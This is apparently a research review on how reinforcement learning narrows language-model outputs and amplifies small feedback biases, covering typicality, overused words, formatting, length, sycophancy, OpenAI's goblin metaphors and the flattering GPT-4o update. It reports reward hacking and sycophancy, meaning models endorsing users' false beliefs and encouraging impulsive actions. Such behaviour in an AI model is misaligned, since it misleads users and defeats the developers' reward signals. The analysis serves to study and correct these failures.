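Seven leading models were nearly always correct but showed little variety. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 graph-coloring problems eight times each, and all 1,024 answers were correct, but they included only 1.16 different colorings per problem on average. On Python problems with several hundred solutions, 512 attempts produced between one and four different ones. The models weren't compared with versions from before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from these results how much of the lack of variety it caused.

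### Equal rewards preserve the reference model's odds

One explanation comes from the best possible policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies the reference model's odds between two outputs by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in their rewards. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that equal rewards make this factor 1, so the odds don't change. If "red" and "indigo" earn the same reward and the reference model answers "red" 99 times as often, the best policy will too, whatever the value of β. If the rewards differ, the odds change exponentially with the gap.

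GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that equal rewards and a weak penalty tend to produce a target with a single dominant answer. For exactly equal rewards, this is true only if the reference model already has a dominant answer. In the earlier example, the reference model gives the two correct answers probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 and the wrong one 0.5. If correct answers earn 1, the wrong one earns 0, and β = 0.1, the best policy is correct 99.995% of the time and still divides its correct answers 3 to 2.

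Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that without a penalty, a policy repeating one correct answer earns as much reward as one that uses them all. He proves that as β approaches zero, the best policy approaches the reference model with its wrong answers filtered out. Equal rewards therefore don't explain the collapse that d'Aliberti and colleagues measured, so the cause must come from the training process.

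### How a head start grows

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze the process with a simple model. Each answer i has its own adjustable number z_i, and its probability p_i is proportional to exp(z_i). Raising z_i takes probability from all the other answers, so it changes the expected reward at a rate of p_i(r_i − r̄), where r̄ is the policy's average reward. Gradient ascent then changes the log odds of two answers at the rate

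d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i(r_i − r̄) − p_j(r_j − r̄).

The probabilities appear as multipliers because training reinforces an answer only when the policy samples it. In the example, the average reward is 0.5, and each correct answer's reward is 0.5 higher. The log odds of the more common correct answer relative to the other therefore grow at a rate of (0.3 − 0.2)(1 − 0.5) = 0.05, even though both are equally good.

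The growth slows as the policy improves, because the average reward rises and correct answers exceed it by less. The equations have an exact solution for this example because exp(−z₂) − exp(−z₁) stays constant for the two correct answers. In the table, the amount of training is the learning rate times the number of steps.

| Accuracy | Training needed | Leading answer's share of correct answers | Effective number of solutions |
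|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 60% | 1.96 |
| 90% | 9 | 69% | 1.85 |
| 99% | 66 | 83% | 1.58 |
| 99.9% | 560 | 93% | 1.30 |

The leading answer's share approaches 100%, but more and more slowly. GRPO reduces this slowdown by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, which makes the drift about ten times as fast at 99% accuracy.

A higher starting probability can also outweigh a small difference in quality. Suppose the answer with probability 0.3 earns 0.70, the one with probability 0.2 earns 0.71, and the wrong one earns 0. The average reward is 0.352, and the log odds of the slightly worse answer over the better one increase at a rate of 0.3 × 0.348 − 0.2 × 0.358 = 0.033. The better answer starts to gain on the other only once the wrong answer has become rare.

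Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable and write that the argument doesn't depend on unequal rewards. But in their own equation, the probabilities don't change when every answer earns the same reward, because no answer is above average and both terms are zero. The gap between two equally good answers can also shrink. If the answers at 0.3 and 0.2 are both wrong and the one at 0.5 is correct, the more common wrong answer loses probability faster and the two become more equal. The gap grows only when both answers are better than the policy's average, which requires that some worse answer still has some probability. Random sampling can still shift the odds between tied answers, but it doesn't systematically favor the more common one. The model also gives each answer its own adjustable number, whereas a neural network shares its weights across answers, so reinforcing one correct answer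 may make similar ones more likely.

In an experiment by Sinha and colleagues, an agent moved through a grid toward one of two goals with equal rewards. There were 35 paths to goal A and seven to goal B. After training with GRPO and an entropy bonus, the agent went to A almost every time. Choosing evenly among the 42 paths would have taken it there 83% of the time, so training magnified A's initial advantage. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the same self-reinforcing process under GRPO and checks each step of it in small experiments where the full policy is observable. d'Aliberti and colleagues add that collapse is hard to reverse, because a rare solution is rarely sampled and so receives almost no reinforcement.

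### What a KL penalty changes

A KL penalty replaces each reward r_i in the equation with r_i − β log(p_i/π_ref,i). At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so the extra term is zero and the leader gains at the same rate of 0.05. As its lead grows, its adjusted reward falls below that of the other correct answer. The drift stops only when the adjusted rewards are equal, which happens at the exponential optimum, where the odds are back to the original 3 to 2. The two explanations are compatible because the drift equation describes the path of training and the exponential formula describes its end point. But a weak penalty may take a very long time to undo an early lead.

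*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because the best policy gives every output a nonzero probability. This rules out only complete collapse, since an answer could still have a probability of one in a billion, and users would practically never see it.

Dymetman uses a tiny model to show how a penalized policy can collapse even among equally rewarded answers. The model generates sequences of three symbols, and a sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match. The model chooses the last symbol without access to the first, so it can't reproduce the filtered reference model. At β = 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on the three sequences that repeat one symbol throughout. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on one of those three. The filtered reference model would have given about half its probability to the six other correct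 sequences.

A more capable version could represent the right distribution, but at small β the strong early push toward correctness still made it collapse to a single answer. Starting from a policy trained with a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse, which indicates that the path of training mattered.

When d'Aliberti and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with different values of β, larger values, which strengthen the penalty, preserved more solutions but usually lowered the chance that at least one of eight attempts was correct. The penalty worked best where the reference model already used many solutions.

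### A preference for typical text

A third explanation begins with the people who judge the answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that annotators prefer familiar, predictable text even when it is no better. They model the learned reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y),

where α measures the strength of the preference and the reference model's log-probability stands for how typical a text is. To estimate α, they took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and helpfulness. The two responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The more typical response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 when Llama 3.1 405B measured typicality and 0.65 when GLM 4.5 did.

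Substituting this reward into the exponential formula gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β).

The bias gives answers of equal true value unequal rewards, so the optimal policy raises the reference model's odds between them to the power 1 + α/β instead of preserving them. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7. Odds of 3 to 2 become about 15 to 1, and the leading answer's share grows from 60% to 94%.

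The estimates of α may exaggerate this effect for long texts. *Verbalized Sampling* fits α to the log-likelihood per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. The two are the same for a one-token answer such as "red". For responses of T tokens, the exponent would be 1 + α/(βT). With 200 tokens and β = 0.1, the exponent is only 1.03, which leaves odds of 3 to 2 almost unchanged. With the same length and β = 0.001, it is still 3.9. The calculation also assumes that the helpfulness ratings and the reward model's scores use the same scale.

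Equal correctness doesn't guarantee equal true value, either. If typical responses are also clearer, part of α reflects a real difference in quality.

Typicality bias is most relevant to training on human preferences. The head-start effect can explain the narrowing that d'Aliberti and colleagues measured, but typicality bias can't do so directly, because a program supplied those rewards. Neither explanation applies to Mistral, whose tuning reportedly involved no reinforcement learning or preference comparisons.

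### Remedies that change training

GX-Chen and colleagues propose Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which gives extra reward to good answers that the reference model rarely produces. Training multiplies the odds between two answers by exp(gap/β), where the gap is their difference in reward. Two equally rewarded answers therefore end up equally likely if the rarer one gets a bonus of β times the logarithm of how many times rarer it is under the reference model. For "indigo", which started 99 times rarer than "red", the bonus at β = 0.1 is 0.46. MARA makes all answers that count as good equally likely in this way, so the difference between rewards of 0.71 and 0.70 no longer matters if both answers qualify.

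GX-Chen and colleagues report that the method improved the quality and diversity of outputs from language models and from models that design molecules. It needs no separate measure of diversity, but it depends on identifying the good answers correctly. If a scoring error let a bad answer qualify, the method would make it as likely as the good ones.

Sinha and colleagues instead divide each reward by the current probability of the answer, a method they call inverse probability scaling. This cancels the multiplier that favors common answers. In the example, the log odds of the leading correct answer now change at a rate of −0.2, so the gap closes. The policy settles where each answer's probability is proportional to its reward, so the two correct answers end up equally likely.

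The researchers estimated each answer's probability from how often it appeared within a GRPO group, and trained Gemma 3 4B on three kinds of puzzle with 0/1 rewards. They then measured what share of all valid solutions the trained model found.

| Puzzle | Ordinary GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16% | 44% |
| 3D structures | 32% | 90% |
| Boolean expressions | 10% | 61% |

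A model can also find more solutions by being right more often, so these gains don't measure variety alone. The results on causal graphs also varied erratically with group size. At one setting, the share was 44% with 16 answers per group, 26% with 32 and 42% with 64. In a drug-design task, the method found 7,371 distinct high-scoring molecules, while an established algorithm with the same budget found 5,695.

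Making probability proportional to reward is riskier with a learned score. If the only options are "red", which scores 0.71, and "brown", which is wrong and scores 0.55, the policy would answer "brown" 44% of the time. Adding 5 to both scores doesn't change the preferences that the Bradley-Terry model predicts, but it would raise that figure to 49%. The method therefore needs a score with a meaningful zero, which ordinary reward models lack.

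d'Aliberti and colleagues leave the rewards alone. Their method stores one correct example of each solution the policy finds and keeps training on all of them equally. For a model with 0.5 billion parameters, the best version nearly doubled both the effective number of solutions and the chance that at least one of eight attempts was correct, compared with Dr. GRPO. It can preserve only solutions that the policy has found at least once. Like inverse probability scaling, it also needs a way to tell whether two answers are the same, which is easy for graph colorings and much harder for essays.

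### Asking for several answers at once

Users can recover some variety without retraining. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues ask a model for several answers with their probabilities, for example five jokes about coffee instead of one. The most typical joke is always the same, but a typical list contains different jokes. In creative writing, they found that this made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct requests. They also report that it recovered 66.8% of the diversity the model had before alignment training.

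The stated probabilities may not be essential. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) simply asked 18 open models to list as many valid answers as they could. On questions with a short, fixed set of answers, such as naming a country in North America, the best model covered 96.9% of them within 50 answers. On real, open-ended chatbot prompts, the best model reached only 23.8% of the highest possible score for 50 distinct, high-quality answers.

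Stated probabilities are useful when an application needs a particular mix of answers. Across five test distributions, Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's stated probabilities were off by 0.03 on average, while the choices it made one at a time were off by at least 0.43 under every prompt they tried. An application could therefore ask the model for the distribution and sample from it with an ordinary random number generator.

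## How do small biases in feedback become strong habits?

Random errors in a reward model mostly cancel out across prompts, but a slight bias toward one trait, such as raters' preference for typical text, shifts scores in the same direction every time. When candidates are nearly tied, that bias often decides which one wins. Tests of quality may miss the resulting shift toward the trait, because the winning answers are about as good as the ones they replace.

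In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that combining several reward models into an ensemble reduced reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores by exploiting a reward model's mistakes. But some kinds of hacking survived because every reward model in the ensemble made similar mistakes.

### From 1% of answers to 60%

Suppose 1% of the reference model's answers contain some trait, such as a particular metaphor, and the reward model scores those answers 0.05 higher, all else being equal. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.05 means that raters choose the answer with the trait only 51.2% of the time. With a KL penalty of β = 0.01, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the trait by exp(0.05/0.01) = exp(5), or about 148. The odds rise from 1:99 to 148:99, so the trait appears in about 60% of answers.

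The average proxy reward rises by only 0.03, which a developer could easily overlook. The result depends heavily on β, since the trait would reach 1.6% of answers at β = 0.1 and 99.6% at β = 0.005. Repeated training has an effect similar to lowering β. If the trained model becomes the reference model for a second run with the same reward and β = 0.01, the odds grow by another factor of 148, and the trait's share goes from 60% to 99.6%.

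The bonus also overrides real differences in quality that are smaller than the bonus. If the trait lowers the true value by 0.03, answers with the trait still score 0.02 higher, and the trait's share rises from 1% to 7%. To tell whether a bias has broken ties or overridden quality, researchers need to know how the trait affects true value as well as the score. They can measure the bonus with pairs of answers that differ only in the trait, and use pairs in which the worse answer has the trait to find how large a difference in quality the bonus can override.

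### Words that raters slightly prefer

Chatbots are known for overusing words such as "delve" and "intricate". Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether a slight preference among raters could be the cause. They had a small Llama base model and a version of it trained with instruction tuning and DPO continue 9,853 medical abstracts. "Underscore" appeared 4 times per million words in the base model's text and 125 times in the tuned model's. "Nuanced" went from 0.6 to 51. The tuned model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and all but one of them were also more frequent in its text than in the human-written abstracts.

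The researchers then made 30 pairs of abstracts of nearly equal length, one with many of these words and one with few. They recruited participants in Global South countries, where AI companies often hire raters. The participants chose the version with more of the words in 52.4% of 4,039 comparisons. This corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.10, which would multiply the odds by 2.6 at β = 0.1 and by about 15,000 at β = 0.01.

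The evidence for this preference is weaker than the number of ratings suggests, because each participant rated up to 20 pairs. When Juzek and Ward fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between texts, the standard error was about 1.6 percentage points, which puts 52.4% only 1.5 standard errors above an even split. "Nuanced", the word with the largest increase, doesn't fit the explanation well, since participants chose the wordier version only 46.6% of the time when it contained that word. In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) review an earlier study by Juzek and Ward and also call the mechanism unsettled.

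The paired abstracts came from the same keywords and were probably close in quality, but nobody measured their quality. A cleaner test would be to swap single words in otherwise identical abstracts and ask experts whether the meaning had become less accurate. Wu and colleagues call an expression a tic only if it recurs with little connection to what the context needs, so the right comparison is with human writing for the same purpose and audience.

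### Lists, bold text and emojis

Formatting is easier to study because researchers can remove it without changing the words. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compared answers containing bold text, lists, emojis or other features with copies that lacked them, using 200 pairs for each feature. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the one with emojis 86.75% of the time, counting ties as half a win. One open reward model preferred bold text in 95.5% of pairs but emojis in only 15%.

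To find out how much biased data it takes to produce such a preference, they removed bold text and lists from a preference dataset, then added pairs in which the formatted copy always won. Without any added pairs, the reward model preferred lists 51% of the time. This rose to 71.5% when the added pairs made up 0.14% of the data (at most about 100 pairs), and to 77.5% when they made up 0.7%. For bold text, making 0.7% of the data biased raised the preference from 57.5% to 88%. So few pairs were probably enough because nothing else in the data contradicted them. The two answers in each added pair were otherwise the same, so the reward model could fit the label only by rewarding the format.

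Best-of-n sampling amplified the bias moderately. With a reward model trained to favor both formats, going from one candidate to 256 raised the share of answers with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9% and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. If format alone had decided the winner, nearly every answer would have had bold text. A bonus of about 0.13 standard deviations of the scores would produce the actual rise in bold text if every prompt offered the same mix of formats. The true bonus may be larger, because selection can't change the format when all the candidates share it. When two answers are otherwise identical, a modest bonus can decide most comparisons, and the same reward model scored the bold version higher in 83% of such matched pairs.

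Training amplified the bias much more. The next table shows how often models used each format after Zhang and colleagues trained them with this reward model.

| Model | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27% |
| DPO, all data at once | 4% | 45% |
| DPO, three rounds | 27% | 56% |
| PPO | 23% | 47% |

Three rounds of DPO multiplied the odds of bold text by about 99. In each round, the current model generated new answers and served as the new reference, so the increases compounded. The researchers add that a model can change its formatting more easily than it can improve its content.

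The planted pairs can't explain all of this rise. Other researchers trained a model from the same starting point, using a reward model with no planted bias, and it used bold text in 41.5% of its answers. Ordinary preference data can apparently produce a habit at least as strong.

The matched pairs have nearly the same content, but one answer may still be better, since a list can make a long answer easier to read. Human judgments of such pairs would help settle this. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares people's preferences with those of reward models on pairs created to differ in one feature. The models' preferences differed least from people's on structured formatting, where miscalibration was about 15%, and most on vagueness and jargon, where it was over 50%. A preference for lists may therefore be partly justified, but a preference for vague answers is much harder to defend.

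Formatting can also override quality. In two examples from Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4 ranked answer B above answer A, but reversed the ranking when A had bold text or a list. In one example, both answers calculated a shadow's length correctly and B was only slightly more rigorous. Two selected examples can't establish how often this happens. A larger test would add formatting to the worse answer in pairs with known quality gaps of different sizes, and record at which gaps the ranking reverses.

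Deleting every pair that contained the two formats removed 57% of the training data and made the reward model less accurate. A reward model that scores quality and format separately, and is trained to keep the quality score uncorrelated with format, worked better. This reduced the preference for bold text in matched pairs from 89% to 54.5%, with little change in accuracy elsewhere. Another approach is to train on pairs of answers that differ only in a spurious feature and are labeled as ties.

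### Length and the cost of correcting it

People and AI judges also tend to choose longer answers. Zhang and colleagues found that in nearly 50,000 conversations judged by users of a chatbot comparison site, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the others 160. These figures alone don't establish a bias toward length, because longer answers may contain more useful information. Comparing answers with shortened versions that keep the same information would test whether length itself affects the choice.

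Developers often counter a bias toward long answers by subtracting a length penalty from the reward, but this can create a new problem. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model using GRPO and a learned reward. In some runs they subtracted up to 8 points per 100 tokens, and they repeated each setting with four random seeds. The strongest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens and raised the model's expressed confidence from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

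One likely reason is that hedging takes words, so a length penalty discourages it. Reward models also tend to score confident answers higher. The penalty was also far too large to act only as a tie-breaker. At 8 points per 100 tokens, each token lowered the reward by 0.08, or four times the β of 0.02. By the exponential formula, which is only a rough guide to GRPO, the penalty would raise an answer's odds by a factor of 55 over an equally good answer one token longer. The fall in accuracy indicates that the penalty overrode real differences in quality.

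Standard tests can miss such side effects. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only on a fixed set of test answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias to another trait. This holds even if the testers know every answer's true value, because the optimized policy may produce answers that aren't in the test. They propose optimizing a policy against the corrected reward, then measuring its quality and several other traits, including confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported all the necessary evidence.

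They also retested a published correction for length. In one test, the correction reduced the average correlation between reward and length across all answers from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models favored shorter ones after the correction, and three of them had a stronger length preference than before it. The same-prompt result is the relevant one because an optimizer chooses among answers to the same prompt.

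### When agreeing with the user pays

Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse a user's belief even when it is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the conditions under which training makes it more common. Take a prompt that expresses a false belief, and let p be the share of the reference model's answers that agree with it. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing answers, and m₀ the same average over the correcting ones. The optimal policy weights each answer by exp(r/β), so its share of agreeing answers is

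p·m₁ / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀).

Sycophancy increases exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. When optimization is weak, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so this means agreeing answers have the higher average reward.

Strong optimization gives more weight to the highest scores, which can reverse the direction of a bias. Suppose half of the answers agree, and each scores 1. Of the correcting answers, 90% score 0 and 10% score 3. The agreeing answers have the higher average, and at β = 2 their share rises to 55%. Under the stronger optimization at β = 0.5, it falls to 15%, because the few corrections that score 3 get most of the weight.

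Shapira and colleagues write that the effect nearly disappears if the reference model almost always gives the same kind of answer, which is true for weak optimization but not in general. In the 1% example, which follows the same formula with p = 0.01 and m₁/m₀ = 148, the trait still reaches 60%.

A reward model learns the reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers from mixed pairs, which contain one of each. Comparing two agreeing answers can show which is better written, but not whether raters prefer agreement. If preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, the average reward gap equals the average log odds that the agreeing answer wins a mixed pair. This gap can be negative even when agreeing answers win most mixed pairs. For example, if they win 60% of the time in nine-tenths of mixed pairs and 1% in the rest, they win 54% overall. But the average log odds are about −0.1, so the learned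 reward is slightly higher for correcting answers on average.

When the Bradley-Terry model fits imperfectly, the paper's theorem guarantees a reward gap in favor of agreement only if the raters' bias exceeds an upper bound on the error. That bound is 0.11 when win probabilities are between 10% and 90% and the average misfit is one percentage point. A bias of 0.05 may still survive reward learning, but the theorem can't establish that it will.

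To see how common such gaps are, the researchers took factual questions and added either a user's mistaken belief or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with instructions to agree and 64 with instructions to be accurate. Open reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, answers chosen by best-of-n sampling from a separate model became more sycophantic as n grew. On the other prompts, they became less sycophantic, as the theory predicts.

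Most of these comparisons were not near-ties, because the questions had correct answers and agreeing meant giving a wrong one. Where the reward favored agreement, that preference seems to have outweighed a real difference in quality. The main doubt is that the two sets of instructions may also have produced differences in warmth, assertiveness or length, which Shapira and colleagues did not control for. Comparing answers that match in style and length and differ only in whether they endorse the false claim would isolate the effect of agreement. The prompts also included at least one matter of taste, in which the user asks for the model's favorite color and suggests blue. Agreeing in that case does little to make the answer worse and could act as a tie-breaker.

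The proposed correction subtracts a penalty λ from answers that agree with a false belief. This multiplies m₁ by exp(−λ/β), so the smallest penalty that prevents an increase is

λ = β · log(m₁/m₀),

or zero if m₁ is already no greater than m₀. In the 1% example λ is 0.05, which exactly cancels the bonus. The penalty leaves the odds among agreeing answers unchanged, and likewise among correcting ones. The paper proves that no other policy that meets the constraint stays closer, in KL divergence, to the policy that ordinary training would produce.

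Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with this correction, though they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n. The correction needs a reliable way to detect both false beliefs and agreement with them, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. It also only holds sycophancy at the reference model's level, which may already be too high.

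### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. When OpenAI checked in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1's launch, and "gremlin" by 52%.

The increase was larger with GPT-5.4 and was concentrated among users who had selected "Nerdy", an optional personality with instructions to use language playfully. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

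OpenAI then compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined. A rare word can spread even if the bias favors it on only some prompts, because its share can rise much further than it can fall. In the 1% example, a bonus of 0.05 on half the prompts and a penalty of 0.05 on the other half would still raise the average share to about 30%, if the policy could respond to each prompt separately.

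OpenAI applied this reward only under the Nerdy instructions, but creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without them. Training data then helped spread the habit, because OpenAI used some of its models' outputs for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many examples with goblins and gremlins, and the investigation also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the habit. Each round of imitation can make the habit more common before the next round of reinforcement learning starts.

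OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also removed the reward that favored creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality and still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, to suppress these mentions.

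Many of these choices were probably near-ties, since changing a metaphor seldom affects whether an answer is correct. But the bonus may not have been small. OpenAI calls the rewards for creature metaphors "particularly high", and its 76.2% figure gives the direction of the bias but not its size. Replacing each creature with an ordinary comparison and scoring the answer again would measure the bonus. Blind ratings of the same pairs would show whether readers cared about the difference. If creature outputs also scored higher when they contained more errors than their alternatives, the bonus was outweighing quality as well as deciding near-ties.

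### Several signals in the GPT-4o update

Biases can also combine when developers train on several rewards at once. In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

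A moderate change in weights could make flattery much more likely. Suppose the main reward lowers the score of a flattering answer by 0.05, while user ratings raise it by 0.10. If the main reward has 80% of the weight and user ratings have 20%, flattery has a net penalty of 0.02. If the weights are 60% and 40%, it has a net bonus of 0.01. At β = 0.01, the odds of flattery are about 20 times as high with the second set of weights as with the first.

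OpenAI published no figures for the size of the signals or their weights, and it calls its explanation an early assessment. The case supports the idea that changes that are acceptable individually can combine badly, but it doesn't show that the reward differences were tiny. Before the launch, the model did well on the company's standard tests, and users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but no test in the release process specifically measured sycophancy.

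Flattery may sometimes have been just a tiebreaker between equally useful answers. But answers that encourage anger or impulsive decisions are worse by OpenAI's own standards, even if users rate them highly, so in those cases the training signals outweighed a real difference in quality. OpenAI could measure each effect by scoring two sets of answer pairs with the old and new combinations of rewards. In the first set, both answers would give the same advice, but only one would include praise. In the second, the more agreeable answer would give worse advice. OpenAI could then retrain the model with one change removed at a time to find which signals were responsible and whether the problem appeared only when they were combined.

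## Can training teach a model that two answers are equally good?

A penalty on length or agreement works only if developers have identified the bias and can estimate its size. They could instead teach the model that two answers are equally good. Ordinary preference data can't record ties, because the Bradley-Terry model requires a winner and a loser in every comparison.

### Two ways to model a tie

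In 1967, P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper extended the Bradley-Terry model to judges who can't perceive very small differences. A judge's impression of a pair is the true score gap plus random variation, and the judge declares a tie when that impression falls within a threshold of zero. Let s_A and s_B be the strengths of the two items (the exponentials of their scores), and let ν be the exponential of the threshold. Then

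P(A wins) = s_A / (s_A + ν·s_B), and

P(tie) = (ν² − 1)·s_A·s_B / [(s_A + ν·s_B)(s_B + ν·s_A)].

Roger Davidson's model of 1970 starts from the requirement that allowing ties should not change the odds of A winning against B winning. It makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities. Wins for A, wins for B and ties then occur in the proportions

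s_A : s_B : δ√(s_A·s_B).

*Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019) points out that two equal items tie with probability δ/(2 + δ), and that fitting the scores treats a tie as half a win for each item.

Suppose A scores 1 higher than B, so s_A = 2.72 and s_B = 1. With ν = 3 and δ = 2, equal items tie half the time in both models. Rao and Kupper's formula gives A a 2.72/(2.72 + 3) = 47.5% chance of winning. In Davidson's model, the chances of A winning, B winning and a tie are in the ratio 2.72 : 1 : 3.30, which gives A a 38.7% chance of winning. The table also covers a smaller and a larger score gap.

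| Score gap | Rao-Kupper: A wins / tie / B wins | Davidson: A wins / tie / B wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 25.2% / 50.0% / 24.8% | 25.1% / 50.0% / 24.9% |
| 1 | 47.5% / 41.5% / 10.9% | 38.7% / 47.0% / 14.3% |
| 3 | 87.0% / 11.4% / 1.6% | 66.8% / 29.8% / 3.3% |

In both models, the best-fitting gap for a recorded tie is zero. So if an annotator chooses "tie" for two equally good answers, that single comparison no longer produces an infinite gap.

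### Reward models and DPO with ties

Researchers brought these models into preference training in 2024. In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) calculated that if people behave as Rao and Kupper assumed but have to pick a winner, and break ties at random, a Bradley-Terry model learns gaps that are too small. With ν = 3, a true gap of 1 becomes 0.77 and a gap of 0.01 becomes 0.0075. The error never exceeds log((1 + ν²)/(2ν)), which is 0.51 when ν = 3.

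This error makes near-ties look closer than they are, so it can't explain why optimizers overreact to them. False gaps come from consistent tie-breaking habits and from pairs with very few votes. The calculation excludes both because it assumes random tie-breaking and unlimited data.

Liu and colleagues had no human data with ties, so they used two language models to label which pairs in a well-known dataset had equally good responses. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama 3 70B labeled 847 as ties and Qwen2 72B labeled 3,553. They then trained a small model with a version of DPO that uses Rao and Kupper's formula, using one model's tie labels for training and the other model to judge the results. The new version's win rate against ordinary DPO rose with the share of tied pairs in the training data, and was clearly above 50% when the data contained only ties. The two models' tie counts differ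 by a factor of about four, which makes their labels a poor substitute for human ones, and Liu and colleagues name the lack of human-labeled ties as their main limitation.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, used scores to identify ties instead. For translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality metric. They used the best and worst as a clear pair and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair. For summarization, they first trained a model with DPO on all the data, then, for each prompt, treated the pair with the smallest gap in implied reward as a tie.

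Each tied pair still had a labeled winner, which was the higher-scoring translation or the summary the original dataset listed as preferred. Adding these pairs to ordinary DPO training made the models worse. Models trained on them with Rao and Kupper's or Davidson's formula performed about as well as models trained on clear pairs alone and stayed closer to the reference model. The next table shows the gaps in implied reward on new translation pairs at β = 0.1.

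| Training | Average gap on clear pairs | Standard deviation of gaps on tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 | 13.2 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Rao-Kupper version, clear and tied pairs | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Davidson version, clear and tied pairs | 4.6 | 2.0 |

After training on clear pairs only, the model's typical gap between two nearly equal translations was larger than its average gap between a good translation and a bad one. Adding ties to ordinary DPO shrank all the gaps but didn't improve the ratio of the first to the second. The versions with an explicit tie outcome lowered that ratio to about 0.4.

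A model that has learned that two answers are equally good can still give one more often than the other. Chen and colleagues show that the ideal DPO policy keeps the relative odds of tied answers the same as in the reference model, just as the best policy under a KL penalty does when rewards are equal. Training on ties can keep the model from gaining a new preference, but it doesn't restore variety that the reference model lacks.

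Other researchers have since used similar methods. *TODO* (2024) tested a tie-aware version of DPO on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. *Reward Lightning* (2026) uses Rao and Kupper's formula in a reward model for generated video, because the ordinary formula often left sizeable gaps between the scores of tied videos. It sets ν to 5, which gives two videos with equal scores a two-thirds probability of a tie.

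### Why trivial gaps get full-sized updates

Ordinary preference training scales the update from each pair by 1 − P, where P is the probability the model currently gives to the recorded winner. The update therefore depends on how wrong the prediction is, not on how much better the winner is. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2026) gives the example of two pairs of solutions, one with rewards 0.01 apart and the other with rewards 10 apart, that produce the same training signal. In the paper's problems, a program computes the exact rewards, so the close pair always gets the same label and training keeps pushing P toward 1.

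Their remedy weights each pair by

1 + λ · (reward gap) / (average gap in the batch),

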